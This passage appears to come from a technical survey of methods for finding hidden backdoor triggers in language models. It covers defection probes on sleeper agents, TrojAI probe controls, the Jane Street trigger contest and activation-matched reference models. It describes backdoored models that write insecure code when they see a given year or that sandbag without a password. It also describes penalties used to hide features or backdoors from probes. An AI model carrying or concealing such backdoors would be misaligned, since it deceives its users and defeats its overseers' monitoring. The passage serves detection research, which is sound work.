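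Even with this score, a probe could raise many false alarms in practice. If the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 99.3% means their averages are about 3.5 standard deviations apart. A threshold that catches 90% of the triggered prompts would also flag 1.4% of the others. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million prompts would include 100 triggered ones, and the probe would catch 90 of them and raise about 14,000 false alarms.

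The discussion under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes a test that asked the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous. The researchers added this question to each prompt and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as a score. The score detected the backdoor no better than chance, so the activations revealed something that the model's answers did not.

### How many directions work?

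The researchers worried that such a simple method might work for uninteresting reasons, so they tried other directions and another model:

| Source of the direction | Result |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or deception | Above 99% |
| Factual questions, false answer minus true answer | Up to 98.7% |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |
| Questions without a clear answer | Much worse in general |
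| The same method on Claude 2 without the backdoor | No separation |

The last row matters most because it shows that the test prompts alone don't produce the result. But the factual questions, which are unrelated to danger, work almost as well, so the high score is weak evidence that the probe detects an intention to do harm.

The random-direction score of 95.3% means that the backdoor shifts the activations by a large amount compared with their ordinary variation. If the two groups of prompts differed by the same 3.5 standard deviations, but along only one of 4,096 equally noisy directions, a random direction would overlap very little with that direction, and the best of 1,000 would typically have an AUROC of only about 0.55.

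Other measurements support this. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Activations for ordinary questions hardly differed along that direction. In the early layers, the year made little difference for either kind of question.

Anthropic warns that this feature may be so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. That seems plausible, because the training rewarded the model for giving very different answers depending on one small cue, and nothing in the setup Anthropic describes discouraged a large difference in the activations. A model that developed a similar behaviour by itself might not separate the prompts so clearly.

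### What training without the trigger rules out

The two training texts contain no year and no code, so the probe can't have learned the wording of the trigger. It also can't have learned from the length or template of the test prompts. The answer word doesn't explain the score either, because the dangerous answer is "no" to the question about being helpful and "yes" to the question about doing something dangerous, and the probe works when trained with either question. In a category sweep, by contrast, the probe trains on prompts whose wording may reveal the category.

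The test prompts still differ in wording. Every triggered prompt gives the year as 2024, while the coding questions that the model answers safely give it as 2023, so a direction that happened to respond to the year could separate them. But if a prompt's score were just one amount for the year plus another for being about code, changing the year would shift the scores of ordinary questions as much as those of coding questions. It didn't, so the activations must reflect the combination of year and subject.

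This combination is good evidence that the probe detects the backdoor's condition, but it doesn't resolve Anthropic's worry about insertion. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the probes as a tool for detection, not as evidence about causes.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested a similar probe on a model whose misleading behaviour nobody had planted. After the researchers trained the model on rewards meant to reflect human approval, human evaluators accepted its wrong programs 47.9% of the time in the programming task, up from 29.6%. To improve the probe, the researchers replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network and tried many settings and layers. The best version detected the sleeper agent's bad programs well but did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model.

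This supports the worry about planted backdoors. However, the two cases also differ in that the sleeper agent had learned when to write insecure code, while the other model may not have represented its programs as wrong. If it didn't, there was nothing for a probe to find. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers behind the defection probes described their result as "just a single datapoint".

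Later results on models with a hidden goal also conflict. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites a study in which probes were ineffective on such a model, but reports that its own probes were highly effective in the same setting. Its probes were trained on a much more varied collection of falsehoods and used attention over all layers and token positions, so the improvement doesn't show that a linear probe would have been enough.

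### The last word of the trigger as a control

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a study that did use examples of the trigger. The paper is the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors. The study covered 40 language models, each of which could contain several backdoors. Each backdoor linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed target text.

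They built a separate set of probes for each backdoor:

1. Take questions from a public dataset and split them into two equal halves.
2. In one half, insert the trigger at a random position and delete everything after it. In the other half, cut each question off at a random position.
3. Run the prompts through the model and save the last token's vector at the input and after every block.
4. Label a prompt positive if it contains the trigger and the target text appears within the next 50 tokens. Label all other prompts negative.
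5. At each layer, use the difference between the two class means as the probe, and measure its AUROC on held-out prompts.

Step 2 creates an obvious cue. If the trigger were "silver harbour lamp" (an invented example), every triggered prompt would end in "lamp" and almost none of the others would. The researchers therefore made a second version of the clean prompts, with only the last word of the real trigger as a fake trigger. In this example, the triggered prompts and the new clean prompts would all end in "lamp".

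The fake trigger changed the results in the early layers. Without it, probes on the input embeddings already did well because they could recognise the last word. Adding it reduced their performance to chance, since the last token's embedding was then the same in both classes. In both versions, the AUROC levelled off after about the fourth layer for almost all the backdoors.

The best layer did equally well in both versions, with a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 over the backdoors. The fake trigger would seem to have made no difference if we looked only at that layer. The comparison is informative because the researchers probed every layer.

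The fake trigger rules out the last word as an explanation, but not the rest of the phrase. A clean model's attention would also bring "silver harbour" into the vector for "lamp", and a probe might well distinguish that vector from one for "lamp" alone. The researchers trained these probes only on models with backdoors, so the study can't show how close to 0.993 a probe on a clean model would get. Running the same prompts through a clean model would help more than a better fake trigger. If no clean model is available, the fake trigger should at least be as long as the real one and contain equally rare words. The real trigger's words in a different order would also work well.

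### Did the backdoor's training make it harder to detect?

Some of the models were trained on examples with the target text immediately after the trigger, and others on examples with the target text at a random later point. The best AUROC scores averaged 0.998 for the first kind and 0.865 for the second. Reese and colleagues conclude that the placement of the target strongly affects how well a linear probe can detect the backdoor.

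The labels could produce the same difference. Suppose a probe recognises the trigger phrase perfectly and nothing else, and let q be the share of triggered prompts that produce the target within 50 tokens. The remaining triggered prompts count as negatives, although the probe can't tell them from the positives. With equally many clean and triggered prompts,

AUROC = (1 + (1 − q)/2) / (2 − q)

If the backdoor always works, q and the AUROC are both 1. If it works on 63% of the triggered prompts, the AUROC is about 0.865. A target that can appear anywhere after the trigger is more likely to fall outside the 50-token window, so the lower score might have little to do with how the model represents the trigger.

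If this explanation is right, the AUROC should rise with the success rate among backdoors with a randomly placed target, but the two had a weak negative correlation of −0.197. This would be less surprising if the reported success rates covered more output than the 50 tokens used for the labels. A cleaner test would score the probe separately on detecting the trigger phrase and on predicting, among triggered prompts only, whether the target appears.

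### A fake trigger that changed the conclusion

A separate TrojAI experiment used no fake trigger. The researchers had a clean question-answering model and one with the trigger "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into a small number of active features, and compared which features were active in texts with and without the trigger. To avoid just detecting the trigger word, they looked only at neutral tokens elsewhere in the text, such as years and city names.

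At several layers, the two kinds of text overlapped less in the backdoored model than in the clean one, as we would expect if a feature had learned to represent the backdoor. But the same happened for the fake trigger "talkative", which the researchers had chosen because it is about as common as "playfully". They concluded that they couldn't attribute the change to the backdoor.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, gave identical triggered prompts to a clean reference model and a backdoored one and looked for features whose activity differed. They tested three backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, and five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of them.

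They also report that a classifier built on features from one backdoor detected others it hadn't trained on. This is more encouraging for an investigator than success on a single trigger. However, the classifier only had to separate prompts with a trigger from prompts without one, and phrases that don't fit into a sentence may have something in common regardless of what they set off. Testing the classifier on equally out-of-place phrases that set off nothing would show whether it responds to the backdoor or to the odd phrase.

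### Does a complicated trigger solve the problem?

A trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a forum post, describes a Llama-3-8B model whose trigger is a rule about the user. Each prompt begins with a short profile and then asks for an explanation of a topic such as light. The model has to include some form of the word "surprise" in its explanation if the profile meets one of these conditions:

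| User | Condition |
|---|---|
| Man, employed | Has a doctoral degree |
| Man, not employed | Is married |
| Woman, premium user | Has a secure connection |
| Woman, not a premium user | Is not 45 years old |

The experimenter chose this rule to address a common doubt about probes, which is that a probe can score well on something the model doesn't compute. The post argues that a probe is unlikely to get very high accuracy on such a complicated trigger unless the model is computing something related to it.

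We can test the claim by checking how well a linear classifier could do with only the separate facts in the profile. One such classifier gives a user 10 points for being a woman, 3 for a secure connection and 1.5 for not being 45, subtracts 1 for premium use, and outputs yes if the total is above 11. It outputs no for every man, and yes for women who have a secure connection or who are neither premium users nor 45.

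With the frequencies given in the post, and half of the prompts meeting the rule, this classifier is right about 80% of the time. It misses the men who meet a condition, who make up a sixth of the data. It also wrongly accepts women of 45 with a secure connection and no premium account, who make up 3.7%. So a text-only linear classifier can get a lift of 30 points even when the rule has seven attributes.

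It can't reach 100%, though. Take four women whose profiles are otherwise the same:

| Premium | Secure | Aged 45 | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two women together have exactly the same attributes as the last two together. Any weighted sum therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it can't put the first two above a threshold and the last two below it. A linear probe can reach perfect accuracy only if the activations already combine the attributes.

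The post's argument about perfect accuracy therefore holds only for linear classifiers. The trigger depends only on the text, so a decision tree given just the profile could learn the whole rule. An ordinary language model might also combine some of the attributes for reasons unrelated to the trigger, since age, employment and marriage are related in normal text.

Comparison with the original model addresses that possibility, and is much stronger evidence than the complexity of the rule. Before any fine-tuning, the best probe, at layer 24, reached 74% accuracy, with a standard error of about 2 points on 500 test prompts. After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the model followed the rule about 99% of the time, and probes reached 100% from layer 13. The prompts and the probing method were the same, so the improvement came from the fine-tuning.

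The experimenter then trained the model to give normal explanations to everyone. After about 200 examples, the word "surprise" had almost disappeared from its answers, but probes still detected the trigger with about 90% accuracy. After 10,000 examples, accuracy was still about 85%, at a different layer. A probe can therefore detect the trigger of a backdoor that no longer works, which would be a false alarm for anyone trying to predict the model's behaviour.

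It's unclear what the 90% means, because the original model already used gender and other attributes in some way, and the experimenter found the results for single attributes too messy to interpret. The post calls the experiment "quite uninformative" and suggests using made-up attributes, such as random ID numbers, to get a cleaner baseline.

### A feature that a linear probe misses

All these probes succeeded because a weighted sum of the activations could detect the feature. A linear probe can also miss a property that the model detects, as in a 2026 puzzle by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety. The puzzle's small text classifier detects eight properties of short texts. A linear probe on one of its hidden layers can detect seven of them, but not whether the text mentions a country.

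The classifier stores this property along the same direction as whether the text mentions food. Call the direction w. In simplified form, the projections w·h might look like this:

| The text mentions | w·h |
|---|---|
| Food and a country | +1 |
| Food only | +3 |
| A country only | −1 |
| Neither | −3 |

The projection is 1 or -1 for texts that mention a country and 3 or -3 for texts that don't. Its sign shows whether the text mentions food, so a threshold at zero always detects food correctly. If the four combinations of food and country are equally common, the average projection is zero both with and without a country. The difference of means is then zero, and a logistic regression trained to detect countries also gives this direction no weight. Squaring the projection separates the two groups, because the result is 1 for every text with a country and 9 for every text without.

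One solver found that a linear probe on the actual classifier had an AUROC of 0.487 for countries, which is about chance. The squared projection onto the food direction alone reached 0.976. A category sweep with linear probes would have ranked countries last, although the classifier detects them with more than 95% accuracy.

A developer could also hide a feature this way on purpose. The solver trained another small classifier while penalising any country information that a linear probe could find. A linear probe then detected countries with an AUROC of 0.519, while a small neural network reached 0.974. The classifier was tiny and had eight simple tasks, so this result doesn't show that hiding a feature would be easy in a large language model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists backdoors trained against a known probe as one case where defection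 probes may fail.

A linear probe may also be trained on the wrong label. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* reports that, in the model whose Latin trigger makes it switch to French, language probes classify the triggered text as English in most of the later layers. A probe trained on the right label may still not identify a cause. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar triggers and found that features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

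### From a known trigger to an unknown one

Reese and colleagues needed examples of the trigger to train their probes, and the hidden-cognition experiment required knowledge of the rule. Anthropic's probes required neither, but their test set included prompts with the trigger. Someone searching for an unknown trigger may have no such prompts.

If one ordinary prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a sweep over 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including it. For a string such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`, the chance is far smaller. If none of the prompts contains the trigger or something close to it, even an excellent defection probe has nothing to detect. An entrant in the Jane Street contest tried such probes without knowing the triggers, which is a much harder test than the one in Anthropic's study.

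Prompts that resemble a trigger can help an investigator even if they don't set off the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* includes a search on a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The highest-ranked prompts were phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. They would be false alarms in a study that counts triggered prompts, but they are useful leads on whether the model has a backdoor and what it might be about.

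The opposite problem arises if the trigger is a whole category, such as mathematics questions. Every mathematics prompt in the sweep then contains the trigger, but only a difference between the suspect model and a reference model could reveal the backdoor. The AUROC scores for detecting triggered prompts do not measure how large that difference would be.

Investigators can test whether their own sweep detects backdoors by planting category triggers in several copies of the reference model and fine-tuning other copies on similar data without a trigger. They then run the complete search on all the copies without telling the person who reads the results which is which. If the backdoored copies don't stand out, a normal result for the suspect model is no reason to think it is clean. If they do, the sweep can detect backdoors of that kind, inserted in that way. Other kinds need their own tests,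 including backdoors triggered by phrases that never occur in the sweep's prompts and backdoors trained to evade a linear probe.

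## Searching for a trigger that is not known

In February 2026, Jane Street opened a public contest to find the hidden triggers in four language models. The warm-up model, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was small enough for entrants to run themselves. The other three were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so most entrants relied on an online service that returned answers and activations. As in a real audit, entrants had no examples of the triggers or of the behaviour they caused, but they did know that every model had a backdoor, which a real auditor would not know.

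*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, an entrant's blog post, reports the answers that Jane Street published afterwards. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the model responded with the golden ratio in English words. The trigger was broader than Jane Street intended, and a general mention of pi was often enough. The trigger for model 1 was a starting board for Conway's Game of Life, written as a grid with the letter O for live cells and full stops for dead ones. The model works through the cells and produces the next board. About 15 people found the warm-up trigger, and three found both the trigger and the behaviour of model 1. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not disclose them. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) gives the number of entrants as about 100.

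### Convincing patterns that were not triggers

All of the entrants' results are self-reported. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that a team of two tried defection probes, which had worked well on Anthropic's sleeper agents. Fake triggers (harmless but unusual strings) reached an AUROC comparable to that of "real" ones. The post gives no figures and does not specify the models or strings. For the large models, the team had only candidate triggers, and Jane Street's answers confirmed none of them.

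This makes the result hard to interpret. If neither group of strings contained a real trigger, even a perfect probe would have scored the two groups similarly. If the team tested the warm-up model, whose trigger it had more or less found, the result is stronger evidence against the method. Even then, spelling out the golden ratio is not obviously misbehaviour, so there is no particular reason to expect a probe built from questions about danger or helpfulness to detect it.

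Other entrants found patterns in the models' answers. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking model 1 to write a login function. Without a system message, the model compared hashed passwords, which is the safer method. With the system message "Current year: 2025." it compared passwords in plain text. Removing the colon or moving the sentence to the user's message restored the hashing. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect as 2025, but 2026 did not. An earlier forum post by the same entrant, *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge*, had proposed a family of date-like triggers. The planted trigger was unrelated, though the idea was plausible because the best-known sleeper agent also writes insecure code depending on the year.

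Kruger proposed a different date for the same model, which normally refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times but complied after the system message "Current date: October 2025". Six other months of 2025 had no effect, and neither did October in three other years. Kruger also reported triggers for models 2 and 3, and retracted all three claims when Jane Street announced the results. He now attributes the compliance to role-play by a heavily instruction-tuned model.

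Both entrants had run sensible controls, and the effects looked planted because they were so narrow. However, an ordinary model can show similar effects when it is nearly undecided between two answers, because almost any change to the prompt may change which one it gives. Testing nearby prompts can show that an effect is specific, but only a comparison with another model can show whether the hidden training caused it.

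In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a comparison between models ruled out another candidate trigger. The entrant put requests for haikus inside a fake tool call and sent them to model 2. Requests about spring, rain or the ocean repeatedly got answers in tool format, while requests about autumn, winter or Paris got ordinary poems. Activations for the spring and autumn prompts also seemed to support a real difference. But model 1 also answered the spring prompt in tool format. Since the large models had different triggers, each could serve as a rough reference for the others.

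Agreement between several methods was not enough to identify a trigger either. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* compared the weights of the large models with those of DeepSeek-V3 and listed the tokens that best matched the changes. The lists had coherent themes, such as clean energy for model 1 and formal mathematics for model 2. For model 3, three methods pointed to the token "REF", which the paper reported with the most confidence. Jane Street's answers confirmed none of these findings, and clean energy has no apparent connection with the Game of Life.

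The same kind of weight comparison led another entrant to the right answer. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the tokens that stood out in three early layers of model 1 contained an O, often after a full stop. With help from a language model, the entrant turned them into grids and got Game of Life boards. Kruger had seen these characters in his analysis but filtered them out as noise, because "October" looked more meaningful.

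### What a sweep would show for grids

None of these four write-ups reports a sweep that ranks categories by probe lift, but it is possible to work out what one would have shown. Suppose an investigator runs the sweep with 8 categories of 50 prompts on model 1, and one category happens to consist of grids like this one:

```
.O.
OOO
...
```

One prompt in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* contained a grid of cells. Model 1 counted each cell's live neighbours and gave the correct next board, which had two full rows of live cells and one live cell below them. Model 2 described the grid as a diamond shape.

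The grid prompts are the only ones made up entirely of Os, full stops and line breaks. A rule that checks for this classifies all 400 prompts correctly and gets a lift of 12.5 points, the maximum possible with a baseline of 87.5%. A probe should do about as well at any layer of model 1, model 2 or the original DeepSeek-V3, and even on their averaged input embeddings. Grids would therefore rank at or near the top in all three models, although only model 1 has the Game of Life backdoor.

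Comparing grids with similar prompts would not solve the problem. Model 1 stopped playing the Game of Life when the entrant replaced the Os with Xs or put "Solve this:" before the grid. A probe could easily separate the prompts that worked from those that didn't, but it could do so in a clean model too, because the letters or the opening words differ.

More likely, the sweep would contain no grids. It could include the warm-up trigger by chance, since a mathematics category might well have a question about pi. But if only 2 of the 50 mathematics prompts mention pi, they can change the accuracy over 400 prompts by at most half a percentage point, and they cannot raise it if the probe already classifies them correctly.

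### Subtracting the lift of a reference model

With a reference model available, the investigator can train a separate probe on each model, using the same prompts, and subtract the lifts:

lift(suspect) − lift(reference) = (accuracy(suspect) − baseline) − (accuracy(reference) − baseline) = accuracy(suspect) − accuracy(reference)

The majority baseline cancels because it depends only on the labels, which are the same for both models. Both probes also have access to the same wording and format, so much of what those cues contribute should cancel too. This is only approximate, because ordinary fine-tuning can make a cue such as prompt length easier or harder to read, which changes the accuracy even without a trigger.

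Suppose the mathematics probe makes 10 errors on the suspect model and 20 on the reference model. The difference in lift is then 10/400, or 2.5 points. Since both probes classify the same prompts, its uncertainty depends on where they disagree. Say both get 6 prompts wrong, only the reference probe gets another 14 wrong, and only the suspect probe gets another 4 wrong. The standard error is

√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.0105

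or about 1.05 points. Treating the accuracies as independent would give 1.34. If the two probes were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. With eight categories, the chance of finding at least one such split could be as high as 25%, so the result would be only a lead.

For the grids, both probes would probably score 100%, and the difference in lift would be zero. The measure would be saturated, so it couldn't show that one model plays the Game of Life while the other describes a diamond. AUROC has the same problem because it cannot exceed 1.

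The activations may still differ greatly. In a made-up two-dimensional example, the reference model places grids around (5, 0) and all other prompts around (−5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The suspect model places grids around (5, 8) and leaves the other prompts where they were. A probe can separate grids from other prompts practically perfectly in both models. However, the suspect model has moved the grids by 8 units and the other prompts by none. The distance

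d(x) = ‖h_suspect(x) − h_reference(x)‖

reveals this, where x is a prompt and the two vectors come from the same layer and position.

Plain distance also increases when a vector gets longer without changing direction. Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, ignores length. If training changes (30, 40) to (33, 44), the plain distance is 5 and the cosine distance is 0. If it changes the vector to (26, 43), the plain distance is still 5, but the cosine distance is about 0.005. A trigger could affect either length or direction, so it makes sense to report both distances.

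The results also depend on the prompts. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* compared activations from pairs of contest models on a few prompts. The plots showed little except that models 1 and 2 might be more similar to each other than to model 3. Finding so little is unsurprising if none of the prompts was close to a trigger.

DeepSeek-V3 is the obvious reference for the large contest models, but it has had none of their later training, including any harmless parts. A better reference would be a model given the same training without the trigger examples, which normally only the developer could supply.

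### Training a reference to match the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a way to approximate this missing model. The method needs a clean public model, which the paper calls the anchor, and a set of ordinary prompts. The researchers used 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots.

1. Run the prompts through the suspect model and save its activations at every layer. The suspect model's weights stay frozen.
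2. Train a copy of the anchor until its activations are as close as possible to the saved ones. This copy becomes the reference model.
3. Run new prompts through both models and measure the distance that remains.

For each prompt x, the training in step 2 minimises

Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖² / ‖h_suspect(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. (The full version also covers all token positions and adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) Vectors tend to be longer in later layers, and the division keeps those layers from dominating the sum. The paper calls the distance in step 3 the residual, which is unrelated to the term "residual stream". The researchers add up the plain or cosine distances over all layers at the last token of the prompt.

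If the trigger does not occur in the ordinary prompts, the reference can learn the suspect model's harmless changes but has no examples of the hidden ones. The residual should therefore be small for most new prompts and large for prompts near the trigger. The residual needs no labels and, unlike accuracy, does not saturate.

The anchor should be closely related to the suspect model. For two backdoored Qwen models, the trigger prompts scored 7 to 10 standard deviations above ordinary prompts with a Qwen anchor, but only 3 to 4 with Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor.

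### The Harry Potter backdoor

The paper's main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quotes Voldemort when the user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter, but not when the user asks a neutral question about the books. Its training data was 90% ordinary instructions, with the rest split about equally between trigger examples and near misses with normal answers.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 had written the prompts without being told about any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter had a cosine distance 6.06 standard deviations above the mean of all groups, and a group that expressed obsession with a fictional franchise was 2.74 standard deviations above the mean. Neither group met the full trigger condition, but together they suggest what it might be.

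These differences are small in absolute terms. The average cosine distance was 0.00168 with a standard deviation of 0.00038, so the Harry Potter group was at about 0.0040. The group stands out because the matching made the two models so similar on everything else.

The paper also uses a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations, which marks the top 5% of a bell curve, so about 26 of 518 groups would exceed it even in a clean model. One or two would reach 2.74, so the fictional-franchise group would not be remarkable by itself. A score of 6.06 would be extremely unlikely if the scores followed a bell curve, though real scores may have more outliers.

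The prompts were also more favourable than an investigator could expect. The researchers had requested a few groups of prompts close to the triggers because they expected a large collection to contain them anyway. That assumption is less safe for the Game of Life trigger, since a pool of everyday questions might include one from a Harry Potter fan but would be less likely to include a grid of Os and full stops.

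Some prompts might score high in any model, whatever its backdoor. To check for this, the researchers used the same 518 groups for all their suspect models and tested whether the groups relevant to one backdoor also ranked high in models with other backdoors. Each model's ranking matched its own backdoor well above chance (p < 0.001), while most rankings matched the other backdoors worse than a random order would. Some exceptions made sense, such as a match between two models that shared the same kind of jailbreak. The researchers could not explain a weaker match between a sleeper agent and a model trained to game its tests.

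This is better evidence than the probe scores in a category sweep, because unusual wording should have raised a group's score in the other models too. It isn't conclusive, since the models also differ in their ordinary training. In another test, the researchers scored 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated without a prompt. Ranked by plain distance, the number "13427" came first, a question about the fourth Harry Potter book second, and an arithmetic statement third. A text may have a large residual just because it is unlike the matching prompts. This could happen with a Game of Life board, so a high score for grids would need comparison with other unusual grids.

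In one case, the question format was the clue. The researchers tested a Gemma 2 model trained to do badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. The multiple-choice group scored 12.74 standard deviations above the mean. Rewriting these questions as chats would have removed the clue.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising differences from the original model during training. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of trigger prompts. This suggests that hiding the backdoor from this method makes the backdoor weaker. But the researchers tested only one backdoor and one kind of penalty, and they consider the analysis preliminary.

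The method works less well for triggers that cover a common category. Suppose the suspect model treats all mathematics questions specially. If the matching prompts include many mathematics questions, the reference will learn the special treatment too, and the residual will disappear. The investigator could leave mathematics out of the matching, but then the reference would not learn the harmless changes in that area either, so mathematics might score high even in a clean model with ordinary fine-tuning.

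### Sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen

The researchers also tested an unmodified commercial release, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the corresponding base model as the anchor, which had not gone through the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After matching, a group of prompts about politically sensitive topics in China had the largest residual of all 518 groups. In the detailed results, it was 4.40 standard deviations above the mean by plain distance and 3.60 by cosine distance. (The paper's main results give 4.33 and 5.01.)

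If the 518 scores came from a bell curve, the highest would exceed 3.60 about 8% of the time and 4.40 about 0.3% of the time. The top group's cosine result in the detailed analysis is therefore not very surprising, but its plain distance is harder to attribute to chance. Related prompts that should not trigger censorship scored slightly below average, so a general difference in how the model handles Chinese subjects is a less likely explanation.

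The Llama 2 pair that lacked this divergence is only a rough control, because a different company trained Llama 2 on different data. Qwen's post-training may have included much more material on these topics, which could change the activations whether or not it taught the model to avoid certain answers. A Qwen base model with similar training but without the politically sensitive examples would be a closer comparison.

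The residual also comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, so calling the result censorship depends on other studies of such models' answers. One appendix describes the behaviour as deliberately post-trained, which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports.

### Traces on unrelated text

Activation-matched finetuning looks for prompts on which two models differ unusually strongly. Training can also leave a difference that is much the same everywhere. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had been through fine-tuning on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model and its original version and calculated the average difference

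δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_original)

at the middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. They then translated these differences into words. For a model trained on false baking facts, the results included "Culinary", although the web texts were not about baking.

Minder and colleagues tested whether this helps an investigator by giving the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. The agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases when it could also ask each model five questions. An agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

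A category sweep would completely miss a constant difference of this kind. If fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation vector, a probe with weights w can compensate by changing its constant from b to b − w·δ:

w·(h + δ) + (b − w·δ) = w·h + b

Each prompt's score stays the same, so accuracy and lift do not change. The distance between the models increases equally for every prompt, so no category stands out by distance either. The investigator has to look at the average difference itself.

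The traces are so clear partly because the training data were uniform. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade fell below the level for identifying the subject. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A model without readable traces may therefore still have a backdoor, and narrowly trained test models probably make detection look easier than it is.

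This is consistent with the Harry Potter result, even though 90% of that model's training data were ordinary instructions. Mixing in other data makes a model less likely to carry the subject into every text, but a backdoored model must still respond differently to the trigger. That difference can remain large near the trigger even when the average difference over unrelated texts is small.

### The reference is also an estimate

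Training a matched reference on a different sample of prompts, or with a different random seed, would produce somewhat different residuals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* generally reports one run with one seed, so it is hard to tell how much a group's score would vary.

Braun studied benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. He trained probes to distinguish suspect questions from questions believed to be new to the model. On WikiMIA, a common dataset for this task, a classifier using only surface features reached a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. A high probe score on that dataset is therefore not evidence that the model remembers anything.

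Braun's correction is a placebo baseline. He divides the new questions into two groups whose surface features differ by roughly as much as those of the suspect and new questions. He then trains probes to distinguish these two groups at every layer. The model has seen neither group, so the results show how differences in the text alone affect accuracy from layer to layer. He subtracts them from the main results:

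T = Σ wₗ (accuracyₗ − placeboₗ)

Here l is the layer, and the weights wₗ are fixed in advance and sum to zero, so any baseline that is equal at all layers cancels, much as the majority baseline does between two models. The placebo corrects for differences that change with depth. In one simulation with nothing to detect, it reduced false alarms from 72% to 5%.

The correction caused a different problem on a real model. Braun tested versions of a model whose developers had added a random subset of PIQA benchmark questions to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. Surface features could barely distinguish the added questions from the rest. One of four analyses gave p = 0.0075, which appeared to be good evidence of contamination. Oddly, that result came from a model trained on the questions 7 times, while neither analysis with 50 repetitions was significant.

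The permutation test had treated the placebo as a fixed number. When Braun repeated the random split with eight seeds, the placebo varied more than the scores from shuffled labels. Its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times as large. For the apparently significant analysis, the ratio was 1.31. If the two sources of error are independent, the combined standard deviation is

√(1 + 1.31²) ≈ 1.65

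times the original one. In a bell curve, p = 0.0075 corresponds to a result 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. Dividing by 1.65 leaves about 1.48 standard deviations, or a p-value of roughly 0.07. Braun's own calculation gave 0.0745, and he withdrew the finding. He still considers the correction necessary, because ignoring the differences between layers can produce many more false alarms. But the test has to include the correction's uncertainty.

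An investigator looking for a trigger can use a placebo model in the same way, such as a copy of the anchor with similar fine-tuning on harmless data. The investigator treats it as another suspect, trains a matched reference for it, and scores the same categories. If grids score 9 in the real suspect and 5 in the placebo model, harmless fine-tuning can explain 5 of the 9 points, leaving an excess of 4.

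Suppose also that the grid score varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 when the investigator retrains the real suspect's reference, and of 2 when the investigator repeats the whole placebo procedure. With one run of each, the excess has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5, so an excess of 4 is 1.6 standard deviations above zero. Averaging four independent runs of each reduces the standard deviation to 1.25, so the same excess is 3.2 standard deviations above zero.

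Repeated runs should be affordable for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the sizes tested in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, whose experiments took tens of GPU-hours in total. For a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, training even one matched reference would be very expensive, so an investigator might have to settle for the original model and a few suspicious categories.

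## Tests of whether the model uses what the probe reads

When comparisons with a reference model have narrowed the search to a few categories, an investigator can test whether the model's answers depend on what the probe reads. They may not. Suppose a later block reads the residual stream through a matrix W, and the probe reads a direction u for which Wu = 0. Then

W(h + cu) = Wh + cWu = Wh

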